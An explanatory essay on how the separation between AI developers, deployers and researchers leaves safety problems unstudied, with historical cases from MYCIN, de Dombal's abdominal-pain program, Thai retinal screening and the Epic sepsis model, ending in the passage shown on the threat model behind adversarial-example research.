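# How the separation between AI research and deployment shapes which safety problems are studied

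## What separates AI research from use, and how a problem can go unstudied

Most AI systems pass through several organisations before anyone relies on them. A developer trains a model, now usually one that can handle many different tasks, and a deployer puts it into a product or service. One company may do both, as when a developer runs its own chatbot, but many deployers rent a model that someone else trained. Deployment means that people or organisations use the system for their own purposes rather than to test it.

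Safety research studies how AI systems fail or do harm, and how to prevent it. Pre-deployment research examines a model's behaviour under test conditions, before or apart from its use. Post-deployment research draws on evidence from actual use, such as logs, field studies, user trials and reports of problems. Different people tend to do the two kinds of research, in different places, so one group can miss a problem that is obvious to the other. The following hypothetical case shows how this can happen.

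### From a training run to a patient

A developer trains a general language model before anyone has considered using it in hospitals. The developer's staff choose the training text, decide which answers to reward, and see what goes wrong during training. They publish papers about some of their methods but keep the data private.

Next the developer tests the model. An evaluation team picks the benchmarks (fixed sets of test items with a scoring rule, used to compare models). For medicine, these might be exam questions with one correct answer each. Hired testers try to get the model to answer requests it should refuse. The team sees every miss. The developer publishes the scores with the release, and outsiders never again get as full an account of how the model behaves.

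Then a software firm rents the model through an API, a connection that lets the firm's program send text to the model and receive answers. The firm writes the standing instructions, links the model to the hospital's leaflets and chooses the guardrails, which are software that screens the model's inputs or outputs for unsafe content. The system patients use will therefore differ from the one the developer tested. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, point out that many protections in a developer's own app may be missing when another company uses the model through an API. Responsibility for safety passes to that company, and they find little or no published research on how widely or how well such companies install guardrails. In the invented case, the firm tests the system on two hundred questions its engineers wrote, records the failures in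 a bug tracker and publishes a brochure.

The hospital decides which patients get the chatbot and whether a nurse reads along. It bought the product for questions about appointments and discharge instructions, but patients also ask about chest pain. A patient may not notice when an answer is bad. A nurse in the emergency department may hear that "the computer said to wait" but have no form for reporting it. The firm holds the transcripts, but reporting a failure could lose it customers. An incident is a recorded event in which an AI system caused or nearly caused harm, so what happened becomes one only if somebody records it. A doctor with research time might publish a case report, but probably nobody will.

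The rules of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, give an idea of how much of this the developer would see. Since March 2023, OpenAI has not trained its models on API data unless the customer opts in, and by default it keeps logs for abuse monitoring for up to 30 days. OpenAI's *HIPAA-Eligible Endpoints* (2026), named after the American health-privacy law, allowed patient data in the API only under one of two settings, both of which keep nearly all customer content out of the abuse logs. Customers who choose those settings must themselves make sure that their users follow OpenAI's policies. Under newer arrangements, OpenAI can scan such traffic automatically, and one of them also lets staff read what the scanner flags.

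The developer can therefore see some of how its model is used. But abuse monitoring exists to catch misuse, and a chatbot that tells a patient with a blood clot to rest has given dangerous advice without anyone misusing it. Most patients also would not want a developer's engineers reading their messages, so some of the separation between researchers and use is justified.

### Three separations

The hospital case shows the separation between developer and deployer most clearly. The developer knows the model but has never seen the ward, and the software firm cannot retrain the model its product is built on. Lawyers use "deployer" differently, which causes confusion. The EU's AI Act, on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, defines a deployer as whoever uses a system under its own authority. That would make the hospital the deployer and the software firm a "downstream provider". The same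 definitions describe post-market monitoring, the collection and review of experience from use, as a task for providers of AI systems, which here points to the firm.

Research and product teams can be just as separate inside one company. Researchers pick questions that other researchers will recognise, while product staff read complaints and patch the model's instructions without writing a paper. Putting the two teams together may help, but it can also mean that fewer findings are published. Strauss and colleagues describe corporate research teams becoming tightly integrated with product teams while companies keep more of their findings internal, and they take both as signs of a commercial race. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) considers a legal duty to share internal research where evidence shows that a company suppressed it, but raises the possibility that companies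 would respond by doing less research.

Another divide is between companies that hold usage data and researchers outside them. According to Strauss and colleagues, only the companies have the interaction logs, internal incident reports, data used to adjust the models and internal test results. A university group that wanted to study the hospital chatbot would need consent from both the firm and the hospital, and academic partnerships of this kind typically impose tight conditions and require the company's approval before publication. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* notes that even with the data, independent researchers could not match what technology companies spend on studying their own platforms.

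### Coverage, transfer, uptake

These separations can leave a safety problem unsolved in different ways, and it pays to keep them apart.

A coverage gap is a kind of failure that occurs in use but that researchers have hardly studied. For example, a patient might write to a hospital's chatbot about the same chest pain eleven evenings in a row, describing it a little more mildly each time. No study has looked at how a chatbot handles this pattern.

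A transfer gap occurs when a result that researchers measured in a test does not hold in use. For example, a model that does well on medical exam questions, which supply every relevant detail, may do worse when a patient leaves one out.

An uptake gap occurs when deployers do not apply a published finding. For example, researchers have described an inexpensive check that catches made-up drug doses, but a firm left it off because it slowed replies.

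More research of the usual kind would not directly help with any of these problems. For the fading symptom, someone has to report the complaint from the ward to the people who choose research questions, because a better score on existing benchmarks would not get the problem studied. For the exam result, researchers need to run a study with actual patients, or with people who behave like them, to find out where the score stops predicting anything. Fixing the missing dose check requires a clause in the hospital's contract, a standard, a regulator or a lawsuit, because the firm would not read another paper on invented doses.

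These gaps are hard to tell apart in practice. An apparent coverage gap may turn out to be an uptake gap once somebody finds an earlier paper on the problem. Researchers can show a transfer gap only if they have measurements from both the test and actual use, and outsiders often have only the test. Uptake gaps are the hardest to identify. If hardly anyone has studied which guardrails deployers install, as Strauss and colleagues report, then uptake is itself a coverage gap, and nobody can say how often known remedies go unused.

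### Undone science

A coverage gap can arise because nobody thought of the question, or because people asked for the research and no institution paid for it. Sociologists call the second case undone science. *Undone Science* (Frickel, Gibbon and colleagues, 2009), which builds on earlier work by co-author David Hess, defines it as research that social movements or other civil society groups identify as potentially of broad benefit but that remains unfunded, incomplete or ignored. Research is expensive, and well-placed groups decide what public and private money pays for, so knowledge tends to follow their interests and assumptions. *Undone Science* describes this as only a tendency, because funders differ, elites disagree, and some projects need no outside money. Hess's 2016 book, as quoted in Science for the People's *Science as Social Struggle*, calls undone science "a structured absence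 that emerges from relations of inequality".

Their most instructive case concerns chlorine. Jeff Howard, another co-author, interviewed 27 regulators, campaigners, chemists and others about a dispute centred on the Great Lakes. American and Canadian regulators judged chlorinated chemicals one at a time and restricted a substance once someone had shown it was harmful. Greenpeace and the International Joint Commission, a US-Canadian advisory body, wanted to presume that the whole class was dangerous. The class, including by-products and breakdown products, contained tens or perhaps hundreds of thousands of substances. Nobody could test them all, so the critics regarded the science as undoable as well as undone. They also thought that each call for research on a particular chemical lent support to the substance-by-substance system that had produced the backlog. Industry had spent decades developing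 chlorine chemistry, and the alternatives that might have replaced it never got the same investment.

General AI models pose a similar problem, because every product built on one has its own instructions, documents and users, and no developer can test all the combinations beforehand. Even a sincere demand for "more testing" can therefore change little. The parallel is only suggestive, though. Frickel and colleagues draw three of their four cases from environmental health, rely mainly on interviews or participant observation in all four, and say they cannot settle how far the idea generalises.

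Two of their other cases bear on the hospital. In Norco, Louisiana, residents took their own air samples with bucket devices instead of waiting for a research programme on air pollution, and used the results to challenge official assurances. They could do that because anyone can sample the air. A patients' association that wonders how the chatbot answers in Portuguese can collect its members' own conversations, but it has no way to find out how typical they are. The other case shows that pressure from civil society can also leave research undone. Alcohol researchers told Joanna Kempner, also a co-author, that they wanted to run trials of controlled drinking but felt unable to, because Alcoholics Anonymous had succeeded in defining treatment as lifelong abstinence.

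### Bush's sequence and Pasteur's quadrant

If research close to use struggles for money and standing, an old view of how science leads to practical benefits may be part of the reason. Vannevar Bush, who ran the American government's research office during the Second World War, told the President in *Science—the Endless Frontier* (1945) that basic research is "performed without thought of practical ends". In his account, basic research produces general knowledge, which he called scientific capital. Applied research then uses that knowledge to give complete answers to particular problems, and new products follow. Bush wanted the state to fund basic research because he thought it was falling behind. By his estimates, industry and government, whose research was almost all applied, spent six times as much on research as universities and research institutes in 1930, and nearly ten times as much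 in 1940.

Donald Stokes, a political scientist, argued against the sequence from basic to applied research in his 1997 book *Pasteur's Quadrant*. *Completing the Bush Model*, a short version of his argument, uses Louis Pasteur as its main example. Pasteur laid the foundations of microbiology while working on spoiled wine, sick silkworms and rabies, so he belongs at both ends of a line from basic to applied. Stokes therefore replaced the line with two separate questions, whether research seeks fundamental understanding and whether considerations of use inspire it. The physicist Niels Bohr's work meets only the first criterion, Thomas Edison's only the second, and Pasteur's both. Stokes called Pasteur's kind of work "use-inspired basic research". *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025) applies that label to the testing of AI.

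Irving Langmuir may be the more relevant example in Stokes for safety. Langmuir became fascinated by the surfaces of electronic components that General Electric and other firms were making, and won a Nobel Prize for working out their physics. No scientist had seen those surfaces before the technology produced them. Similarly, the patient who plays down the pain each evening can't be studied until there is a chatbot to write to every night, and a researcher who waits for theory to be applied on the ward will not come across this behavior.

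Stokes chose his examples to show that research with a use in view can be fundamental. They do not imply that research without one is wasted, and his classification includes a quadrant for such research, with Bohr as the example.

### What distance is good for

Division of labour is one strong reason to do a good deal of safety research away from where models are used. A hospital cannot train a language model and has no reason to try, while a developer cannot post observers in every ward, bank and school that uses its model. If one competent team discovers that a model invents drug doses, everyone who deploys that model can benefit without repeating the work.

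Results from controlled tests may also apply more widely. A field study of one chatbot in one hospital describes a product that the firm may have replaced before the study appears. The patients, instructions, model version and staff habits all change at once in ward logs, so it is hard to tell which caused a bad answer. A researcher can change one at a time in a laboratory. An experiment that explains why a model gives way when a user insists might apply to products nobody has built yet. This is what Bush meant by general knowledge, which helps with many practical problems even if it completely solves none of them. He added that many of the most important discoveries came from experiments with quite different aims, which is a reason not to base the whole research agenda on this year's complaints.

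Concern for independence also separates research from use. Bush thought industry was too bound by fixed goals and commercial necessity to be a good home for basic science, whereas universities could protect people whose results upset current beliefs or practice, as safety findings do almost by definition. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) has a section on how easily interests mix, which reports that five of a prominent article's seventeen authors had undisclosed affiliations with for-profit companies. The article was about evidence-based AI policy. Researchers who need a company's logs depend on its goodwill much more than those who use a test that anyone can run on a public model.

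The strongest argument concerns harms that have not happened yet. If researchers took their questions only from incident reports, someone would have to be hurt before each question came up, which is a bad way to learn about harms that are very large or irreversible. Weidinger and colleagues observe that drug makers must complete staged pre-clinical tests before they put vulnerable patients at risk, that engineers fly an aircraft in simulation before they build it, and that problems caught early are cheaper to fix and allow more thorough remedies. They also acknowledge that some side effects emerge only from complicated interactions at the point of use. For example, an American database of adverse-event reports helped reveal heart inflammation after Covid vaccination, which led to a warning and adjusted dosage advice for boys and young men aged 12 to 17.

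These arguments defend different things, and people sometimes use one to defend what only another supports. Foresight justifies testing before release, and division of labour justifies having a developer and a deployer. Bush argued for research independent of commerce, but a developer's own laboratory can be far from the patient and very close to the sales department. None of these arguments justifies keeping the hospital's transcripts from outside researchers. Privacy is a reason to do so, and *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* treats it as an infrastructure problem. Its precedent is census data, where the sensitive records stay in one central place and nobody copies them off the premises.

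## 1970s to 2021: medical systems that tested well and worked differently on the ward

Medicine is a good place to start comparing how AI systems performed in tests and in use, because the people who built medical systems often worked for different institutions from the people who used them. Hospitals also record what happens to patients, including when a surgeon finds a healthy appendix after a program suggested appendicitis.

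### MYCIN and the ten meningitis cases

MYCIN was an expert system, a program that applies rules collected from human specialists. Doctors and computer scientists at Stanford University built it in the 1970s to advise on antibiotics for serious infections. Doctors often have to choose a drug before the laboratory has identified the microbe, so the program had to work with missing and uncertain information.

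MYCIN's knowledge consisted of several hundred if-then rules. One rule applied to bacteria in the blood when the infection had no other known source, the sample came from a normally sterile part of the body, and the bacteria had probably entered through the gut. Under those conditions, there was suggestive evidence (0.7 on a scale that ended at 1) that the organism was *Bacteroides*. MYCIN worked backwards from the decision it had to reach. It searched for rules that could settle the question, checked which facts those rules needed, and prompted the doctor for any that were missing. *Annotated Typescript of a Sample MYCIN Consultation* reproduces a June 1978 session in which the user types in one answer after another.

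Once the program had a list of likely organisms, it looked for drugs that would cover all of them. It checked for allergies, pregnancy and other reasons to avoid a drug, and calculated doses from details such as the patient's weight and kidney function. A doctor could also ask it to justify its advice.

MYCIN's first evaluation, on blood infections, was encouraging but hard to interpret, because it was not blinded and the specialists disagreed about the best treatment. *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) describes a more careful test on meningitis. A physician who did not know MYCIN's methods picked ten difficult cases from a county hospital's records. The researchers ran the program on a written summary of each case and gave the same summaries to five infectious disease specialists on Stanford's faculty, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student.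 Including the treatment the patient had actually received, each case had ten prescriptions. Eight specialists from other institutions then rated them all, without knowing who had written which or that one prescriber was a computer program.

The raters found 65% of MYCIN's prescriptions acceptable, compared with an average of 55.5% for the five faculty specialists and 30% for the student. MYCIN and the patients' own doctors both covered every treatable organism, but the doctors did so by prescribing broadly. They gave two or three drugs in eight cases, and in six of those, one drug or none would have been enough.

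This was a strong result from a small study. MYCIN received 52 favourable ratings out of 80 and the best faculty member received 50, so the program did about as well as the specialists, but the study can't show that it did better. It used only ten cases, which the physician chose to be varied and difficult rather than typical. Experts also rejected almost half of what other experts prescribed, so there was no agreed set of correct answers to grade a program against.

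The design could not show whether a doctor on a ward would use the program. In every case somebody had already examined the patient, decided which details mattered and written them up. Yu and colleagues acknowledged this, and listed open questions about the program's acceptability to practising physicians, effects on patient care, cost and legal implications.

MYCIN never entered routine use. This is usually attributed to practical problems that better prescriptions would not have solved. The program ran on a research computer with no connection to hospital records, so a doctor would have had to type in information that was already in the chart. Nobody had settled who would be responsible for bad advice either.

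The MYCIN case fits best as a coverage gap. It is unusual in that the researchers had listed the missing questions in print. It resembles an uptake gap because a published result went unused, but no hospital had deployed MYCIN, so no deployer ignored the finding. It isn't a transfer gap, because nobody measured the program's advice in routine use. Institutional separation explains little of the coverage gap, since doctors helped build the system. The computers of the time probably mattered more, as did the decision to grade prescriptions instead of watching doctors work.

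### De Dombal's program leaves Leeds

Tim de Dombal, a surgeon at the University of Leeds, chose the narrower problem of diagnosing sudden abdominal pain and studied it on the ward. Such pain is common, and more than 95% of the patients admitted to his unit with it fell into one of seven diagnostic categories. Surgeons can often confirm the true diagnosis within hours by operating.

His program used Bayes' theorem instead of rules. For each disease it calculated

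P(disease | findings) ∝ P(disease) × P(finding 1 | disease) × P(finding 2 | disease) × …

For each disease, the system multiplied how common the disease is among such patients by how often each finding occurs in people who have it, and compared the results. In one Leeds series, 28% of patients had appendicitis and 49% had "non-specific" pain, for which doctors found no clear cause. Suppose that a certain kind of tenderness occurs in 70% of appendicitis cases and 20% of non-specific ones (both invented figures). Appendicitis then scores 0.28 × 0.70 = 0.196 and non-specific pain 0.49 × 0.20 = 0.098. This one finding makes appendicitis, initially the less likely of the two, twice as likely as non-specific pain. The multiplication assumes that findings occur independently within a disease, which is only roughly true.

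The frequencies came from records of real cases. *Computer-Assisted Diagnosis of Abdominal Pain using "Estimates" Provided by Clinicians* (Leaper, Horrocks and colleagues, 1972) describes a version that drew on 600 earlier patients.

The best-known Leeds trial, in 1971, compared the computer with the doctors in real time on 304 patients in a single surgical unit, as Hasman recounts in a later commentary. De Dombal's team entered what the registrar, a surgeon midway through training, had found on first seeing the patient, and did not show the doctors the computer's answer. The program's most likely diagnosis matched the final one in 91.8% of cases. The most senior doctor on each case was right in 79.6%, despite often seeing the patient some hours later, when the signs were clearer. Surgeons would have performed six unnecessary operations if they had followed the computer's diagnoses, compared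 with the more than twenty they actually performed.

*Computer aided diagnosis of acute abdominal pain* (Adams, Chan and colleagues, 1986) describes a study of the program at eight English centres, with 16,737 patients and more than 250 doctors. This time the doctors could see its output. The first doctor to see the patient made the right diagnosis in 45.6% of cases before the computers arrived and 65.3% in the later test period. Among patients with appendicitis, the share whose appendix had burst before surgery fell from 23.7% to 11.5%. Deaths fell from 1.20% to 0.92% of patients, but that difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.34).

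The doctors improved, but the program did much worse than in 1971. In the 5,739 cases where someone ran it and the final diagnosis was known, its first choice was right 68.2% of the time. Including the cases that doctors had considered too obvious to enter raised this to just over 70%, about twenty points below the Leeds figure.

Adams and colleagues point out that the original study involved registrars, while theirs involved more junior doctors. This is a plausible explanation because the program works only from a form, without access to the patient. If an inexperienced doctor overlooks a sign, the calculation starts from a wrong finding. With medical chatbots, the patient supplies the description. Unfamiliar hospitals can't be the whole explanation, since two of the eight centres were in Leeds. The reference data had also changed, to 6,000 patients from 13 countries, and the trial did not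 separate these possible causes.

The study separated the reasons why the doctors improved. In four of the centres, the researchers divided 112 doctors into groups that received different parts of the package. Accuracy rose from 45.7% to 56.7% among doctors who only had to fill in a structured paper form, which required them to look for every sign. With the form and a computer, it reached 64.8%. The form alone therefore accounts for 11 of the 19 percentage points gained with both. Where doctors also received feedback on their own performance, every hospital averaged at least 68%. *Computer-aided decision support in acute abdominal pain*, a later overview of studies with nearly 100,000 patients, likewise attributes most of the benefit to a constant stimulus towards "doing it right".

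These gains may not all be due to the system, because a comparison of before and after can't rule out that something else improved in the meantime. The trial also had help that an ordinary hospital would lack. Doctors operated the computer themselves in 44.5% of the cases where the researchers encouraged its use, and a research assistant operated it in another 29.6%. Almost a third of the doctors who answered a survey said the system took too much time when they were busy.

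This is a clear transfer gap, because researchers measured the program's accuracy in both settings and it fell by more than twenty points. Yet doctors did better with the package than without it, so judging the program by its score alone would have been misleading. Institutional separation does not explain the drop, because the developers were clinicians and de Dombal's group analysed the data from all eight centres. That probably helped them notice the problem and suggest a cause, but it also meant the people judging the program had a stake in its success.

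### What knowledge engineers left out

In the 1980s and 1990s, the anthropologist Diana Forsythe did fieldwork in AI laboratories, studying the people who built expert systems. She watched "knowledge engineers", the programmers who questioned human experts and turned their answers into rules. She wrote *Knowledge acquisition for expert systems* (1989) with Bruce Buchanan, who had helped to develop MYCIN. The paper gives examples of how this questioning went wrong. Some of the trouble came from poor interviewing technique, and some from the engineers' ideas about what they were collecting.

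Forsythe's *The construction of work in artificial intelligence* (1993) starts with how the engineers described their own jobs. They counted thinking about a problem and writing code as "work", but mostly not meetings, email or keeping the laboratory running, however much of the day these took up. Forsythe argued that the engineers applied the same definition to the experts they studied. An engineer who thinks of a doctor's work as reasoning from symptoms to a diagnosis will not write rules for calming a frightened patient or asking a nurse what happened overnight.

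Their idea of knowledge was similarly narrow. In a student essay, *Knowledge versus Knowledge Representation*, Roy describes Forsythe's criticism that engineers relied on interviews, often with a single expert, and treated what they heard as universal. But experts can't always say what they know, and an office interview is a poor way to learn it, because much of it is habit or depends on colleagues and local routines.

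Expert systems would perform well within their field and then fail abruptly on a case slightly outside it, a well-known weakness that the engineers called falling off the knowledge cliff. The engineers saw this as a technical problem, but Forsythe thought their own assumptions were partly responsible, because nobody writes a rule for something they don't recognise as knowledge. Roy objects that she underrates how much the tools limited the engineers. Any formal way of representing knowledge forces its users to decide in advance what kinds of things exist, so the engineers may have understood more than they could express in it.

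A project on migraine makes it easier to choose between these explanations. The system took a patient's history before each visit and produced an information sheet in everyday language, so a restrictive notation was less of an obstacle. The team also used ethnographers, including Forsythe, who observed consultations and interviewed patients and doctors. According to *Studying Those the Study Us*, Ferguson's admiring review of Forsythe's collected essays, most of the patients had never asked their doctors about what worried them most, which was whether an attack could kill them. The doctors knew it couldn't and considered the question trivial. The designers also left out domestic violence as a possible cause of migraine in women, although the ethnographers' interviews suggested it was one.

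The team had two doctors from the migraine clinic but no nurses, who saw more of the patients and had more experience explaining things to them. Four of the team members who were not doctors had migraines. In private they told Forsythe about their pain and fear and about how little medicine had helped. In meetings they spoke only as professionals and let the two doctors, neither of whom had migraines, speak for the patients.

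These omissions are a coverage gap, and testing would probably not have exposed them if the same team had written the test questions. Institutional separation does not explain them well, because clinic doctors, migraine sufferers and ethnographers all took part in the project. The people who had the missing information lacked the standing to put it into the design, or did not feel free to try. Ferguson was a friend of Forsythe's, though, and her account comes from one participant in one project. It shows that a team can be close to its users and still miss what they want to know, but it does not show how often this happens.

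### Retinal screening in Thailand

Machine learning let developers train a model on thousands of examples that specialists had labelled, so knowledge engineers no longer had to interview specialists for rules. Google did this for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the blood vessels of the retina that can blind people with diabetes. A nurse photographs the back of the eye, and the model grades the picture.

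The model tested well. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (2019) compared it with human graders on 25,326 images from Thailand's national screening programme, using the judgement of an international panel of retinal specialists as the reference. The images came from real patients in the country where Google planned to use the system, so the test was much closer to practice than MYCIN's ten summaries. But the researchers included only images clear enough to grade, which is reasonable for measuring whether a model recognises disease but left out every case in which the nurse's photograph hadn't worked.

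For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020), Beede, Baylor and colleagues observed and interviewed nurses at eleven sites to see how the system fitted into the clinics. Google's *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* places the fieldwork in the provinces of Pathum Thani and Chiang Mai and describes a partnership with Thailand's Ministry of Public Health. Under the existing routine, a nurse looked at each image, then sent it to an ophthalmologist. Most nurses said they felt comfortable judging whether the disease was present, though their ability varied.

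The most often reported finding from this fieldwork is that the system rejected 21% of the images as too poor to grade. The main reason was that a good photograph of the retina needs a dark room, and most of the clinics did not have one to spare. Slow internet connections also held up the queue, because the clinics had to upload each image to a server and wait for the result. When the system rejected an image, the patient was supposed to see a specialist elsewhere, even if the nurse could see nothing wrong, and the trip could mean losing a day's pay.

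The strict image-quality threshold was a safety measure, because a model that grades a blurred picture may miss eye damage, and the patient may not be screened again until the next year. In a bright room with forty people waiting, however, the threshold creates extra work for the nurse and extra journeys for patients. These problems don't arise in a test that excludes poor images, and an accuracy score doesn't measure them.

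Later evidence indicates that the model also worked in the clinic, although people sometimes say it failed there. *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* followed 7,651 patients in the Thai programme between December 2018 and March 2020, with regional specialists checking every image as a precaution. The system was 94.7% accurate at detecting sight-threatening retinopathy, and 31.5% of patients received a referral for eye disease, poor vision or an image that could not be graded. A commentary, *Artificial Intelligence Deployment Diabetic Retinopathy*, accepts that the system is robust but says that important questions remain. It discusses whether more patients would follow up a referral if they received it on the spot, and whether the system would free staff for other work.

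The problem in the Thai clinics was therefore mainly a gap in what had been tested. The model still recognised disease well in use, but earlier studies had not examined what would happen to patients whose photographs were too poor to use. The separation between research and deployment explains part of this, since engineers who had never worked in those clinics had little reason to think about the lighting there. Still, the developer sent its own researchers to the clinics, found the problem within a few months of fieldwork, and published the findings.

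### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a disordered response to infection that damages the body's organs. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* cites a 4% increase in mortality for each hour that treatment is delayed, so an early warning could save lives. Epic Systems, an American company that sells electronic health records, offered its customers a model that calculated a risk score from each patient's record. The first version was a penalised regression, which added up items from the record using the same weights in every hospital.

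In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) checked that version at the University of Michigan's hospital. They compared the scores the model had produced during past hospital stays with which patients had developed sepsis. A common measure for this is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model gives 1. The study is usually cited for an AUC of 0.63 in Michigan, compared with 0.76 to 0.83 in Epic's own information for customers.

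An AUC does not tell a nurse how many alarms to expect. For that, one needs an alarm threshold and three rates. In the usual account of the Michigan study, about 7% of stays involved sepsis. At the threshold that the researchers examined, the model flagged 33% of the stays with sepsis (its sensitivity) and correctly stayed silent in 83% of the others (its specificity). Applied to 1,000 hospital stays, these rates give the following numbers:

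| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 23 | 47 | 70 |
| No sepsis | 158 | 772 | 930 |
| Total | 181 | 819 | 1,000 |

Of the model's 181 alarms, 158 (about seven in eight) are false, so a nurse who responds to every alarm will usually find nothing. The model also misses 47 of the 70 patients with sepsis, which means that relying on it to catch sepsis would leave about two in three cases undetected.

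The false alarms and the missed cases have different causes. Because sepsis is uncommon, even a good model produces many false alarms. A hypothetical model with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90% would catch 56 of the 70 cases and still raise 93 false alarms, which a hospital could accept if checking a patient is quick. The real model missed 47 of the 70 cases, which is harder to excuse. Lowering its threshold would catch more of them, but because its AUC is 0.63, doing so would also add many false alarms.

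*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that external tests of the first version of Epic's model produced AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83, the top of Epic's own range. Epic's figures were therefore achievable, but a hospital could not assume it would get them. Some of the spread in results may come from differences in method. The score changes throughout a stay, so a study that takes each patient's highest score can reach a different result from one that assesses every prediction separately. Studies also define sepsis differently.

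Epic released a second version in November 2022. It replaced the fixed formula with an ensemble of decision trees trained on each hospital's own data, and it used a current consensus definition of sepsis. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested it on 227,091 hospital encounters in four American health systems and found AUCs between 0.82 and 0.92. These are much higher than Michigan's 0.63, but the hospitals and methods differ, so the comparison isn't strict. Results still varied widely between institutions. The positive predictive value (the share of alarms that are correct) was low, so most alarms were probably still false, and the alert burden was heavy. The paper recommends that hospitals validate the model on their own patients and find ways to silence some alerts.

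The first version shows a transfer gap, and institutional separation explains much of it. Epic built the model and measured its accuracy, while hospitals with different patients and record-keeping habits had to deal with its alarms. There are also signs of an uptake gap. According to the same multicentre study, health systems commonly introduce sepsis prediction tools without validating them internally, although researchers had by then repeatedly shown why they should. A hospital does not need the vendor's training data or source code to validate a tool. The Michigan team worked where the model was in use, so it could compare the model's scores with patients' later diagnoses.

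## 2012 to 2022: researchers' problems compared with practitioners' problems

Most machine learning researchers of the 2010s developed methods meant for any field, tested them on datasets that other people had collected, and published when the results beat earlier ones. They had no real-world outcomes to check their methods against, unlike a hospital, which can eventually compare a diagnostic program's advice with what happened to the patients. From 2012 onwards, a few researchers, many at technology companies, asked how well the problems in these papers matched those of people who ran real systems.

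### What a paper had to contain

In *Machine Learning that Matters*, Wagstaff (2012) reviewed 152 papers from the 2011 International Conference on Machine Learning, one of the field's main conferences. Of the 148 that included experiments, 57 used synthetic data and 55 used the University of California, Irvine (UCI) archive, a public collection of datasets. Thirty-four used no data from other sources. Only one of the 148 interpreted its results in terms of the field that the data came from.

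Two of the archive's best-known datasets describe irises and mushrooms. Wagstaff saw no sign that years of competition for the best iris or mushroom classifier had affected botany or mycology. An accuracy of 80% may be enough for sorting irises, but someone deciding whether a mushroom is safe to eat would want 99% or more. Papers that averaged a method's accuracy over many datasets hid this difference.

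She blamed the field's standards for publication. A project that helps anyone outside machine learning starts with finding a problem and deciding what data to collect. Next, researchers choose a method, run it and measure the result. Finally, someone has to interpret the result with experts and persuade people to use it. Reviewers at the main venues looked for a new algorithm or theoretical analysis, which rewarded only the middle stage. Researchers could skip the first stage by using ready-made datasets, and reviewers did not ask about the last.

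Wagstaff proposed six "Impact Challenges" that would reward the whole sequence and that nobody could meet with a downloaded dataset alone. They included saving $100 million through better decisions, halving cybersecurity break-ins and saving a life through a diagnosis.

Wagstaff's count covers one conference in one year, and she did not say what counted as interpretation. Applied work had its own conferences, so she probably missed some of it. A paper on algorithms can also reasonably leave mycologists to interpret its results on mushroom data, as long as the results reach them, which Wagstaff thought rarely happened.

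### Why nobody wanted to do the data work

A team at Google later found a similar order of prestige among people building systems for use. In *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work*, Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues (2021) interviewed 53 practitioners: 23 working in or on India, 16 in the United States and 14 in East and West Africa. Their projects covered areas such as cancer detection, crop disease, loans and poaching. The title quotes a practitioner who worked in healthcare in India.

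The researchers looked for "data cascades", in which a problem with the data causes further problems later in the project. Of the 53 practitioners, 92% had experienced at least one cascade and 45.3% had experienced two or more in a given project. In one example, models trained on clean photographs to detect eye disease missed it in use when the images had specks of dust on them. The tests that preceded Google's fieldwork in Thailand had also left out poor-quality photographs.

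Another team built a model to predict where poachers would strike. Patrollers disputed its predictions, and most poaching attacks turned out to be missing from the data. Acting on the model could have concentrated patrols in the wrong places and left others open to poachers. Problems caused by the physical environment, such as wind moving a camera, took up to two or three years to appear, almost always after release.

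The practitioners knew that data mattered, but they had little reason to spend time on it. Work on models led to publications, citations and jobs, while improvements to data were hard to track. Many clients and funders would not pay for careful collection, especially in India and Africa. University courses used small, clean datasets, some from the UCI archive, but 74% of the practitioners had to collect data from scratch.

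The 92% figure is not an estimate for AI projects in general, because Sambasivan and colleagues recruited partly through personal contacts, asked specifically about data problems and relied on what people told them. The pandemic prevented them from watching people work. They describe most cascades as avoidable but did not compare these projects with others that had spent more on data. The interviews are better evidence of why people neglected data than of how much harm the neglect did.

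### The small-perturbation attack

Security research had a more specific mismatch. An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has designed to make a model err. Christian Szegedy and colleagues had shown that a tiny change to a picture, often invisible to a person, could make a good image classifier give it the wrong label. Many later papers treated this as a security problem and looked for defences. They usually described the attack like this:

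δ\* = arg max L(x + δ, y), subject to ‖δ‖ₚ < ε

Here x is the original picture as a list of numbers, y is its correct label and δ is the change to each number. L is the loss, which measures how wrong the model's answer is. The attacker looks for the change that makes the loss as large as possible while the size of the change, ‖δ‖ₚ, stays below a limit ε. Under one common measure, no pixel may change by more than ε.

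A made-up example shows why such small changes can be enough. Suppose a classifier multiplies each of a picture's 10,000 pixels by a weight of either +0.01 or −0.01 and adds up the results. Changing one pixel by 0.01 changes the total by only 0.0001. But if an attacker changes every pixel by 0.01 in the direction that raises the total, the total rises by 1, which may well change the label. Real networks are more complicated, but an attacker can similarly use the gradient (the rate at which the loss changes with each pixel) to choose the direction in which to change each pixel.

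The formula also contains a threat model, an account of what an attacker wants, knows and can do. This attacker receives a picture someone else chose and may alter it only slightly. To find the best alteration, the attacker needs access to the model's internals or, without that, many queries to the model.

### Whether anyone faced this attacker

In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) found these rules in well over fifty recent papers. They looked for a real product to which the rules applied, but found no convincing case in which an attacker had to keep the change undetectable. Someone illegally streaming a pay-per-view boxing match can crop the picture or add a border to get past a copyright filter, because viewers will tolerate it. Spammers write their messages from scratch, so they have no original to stay close to.

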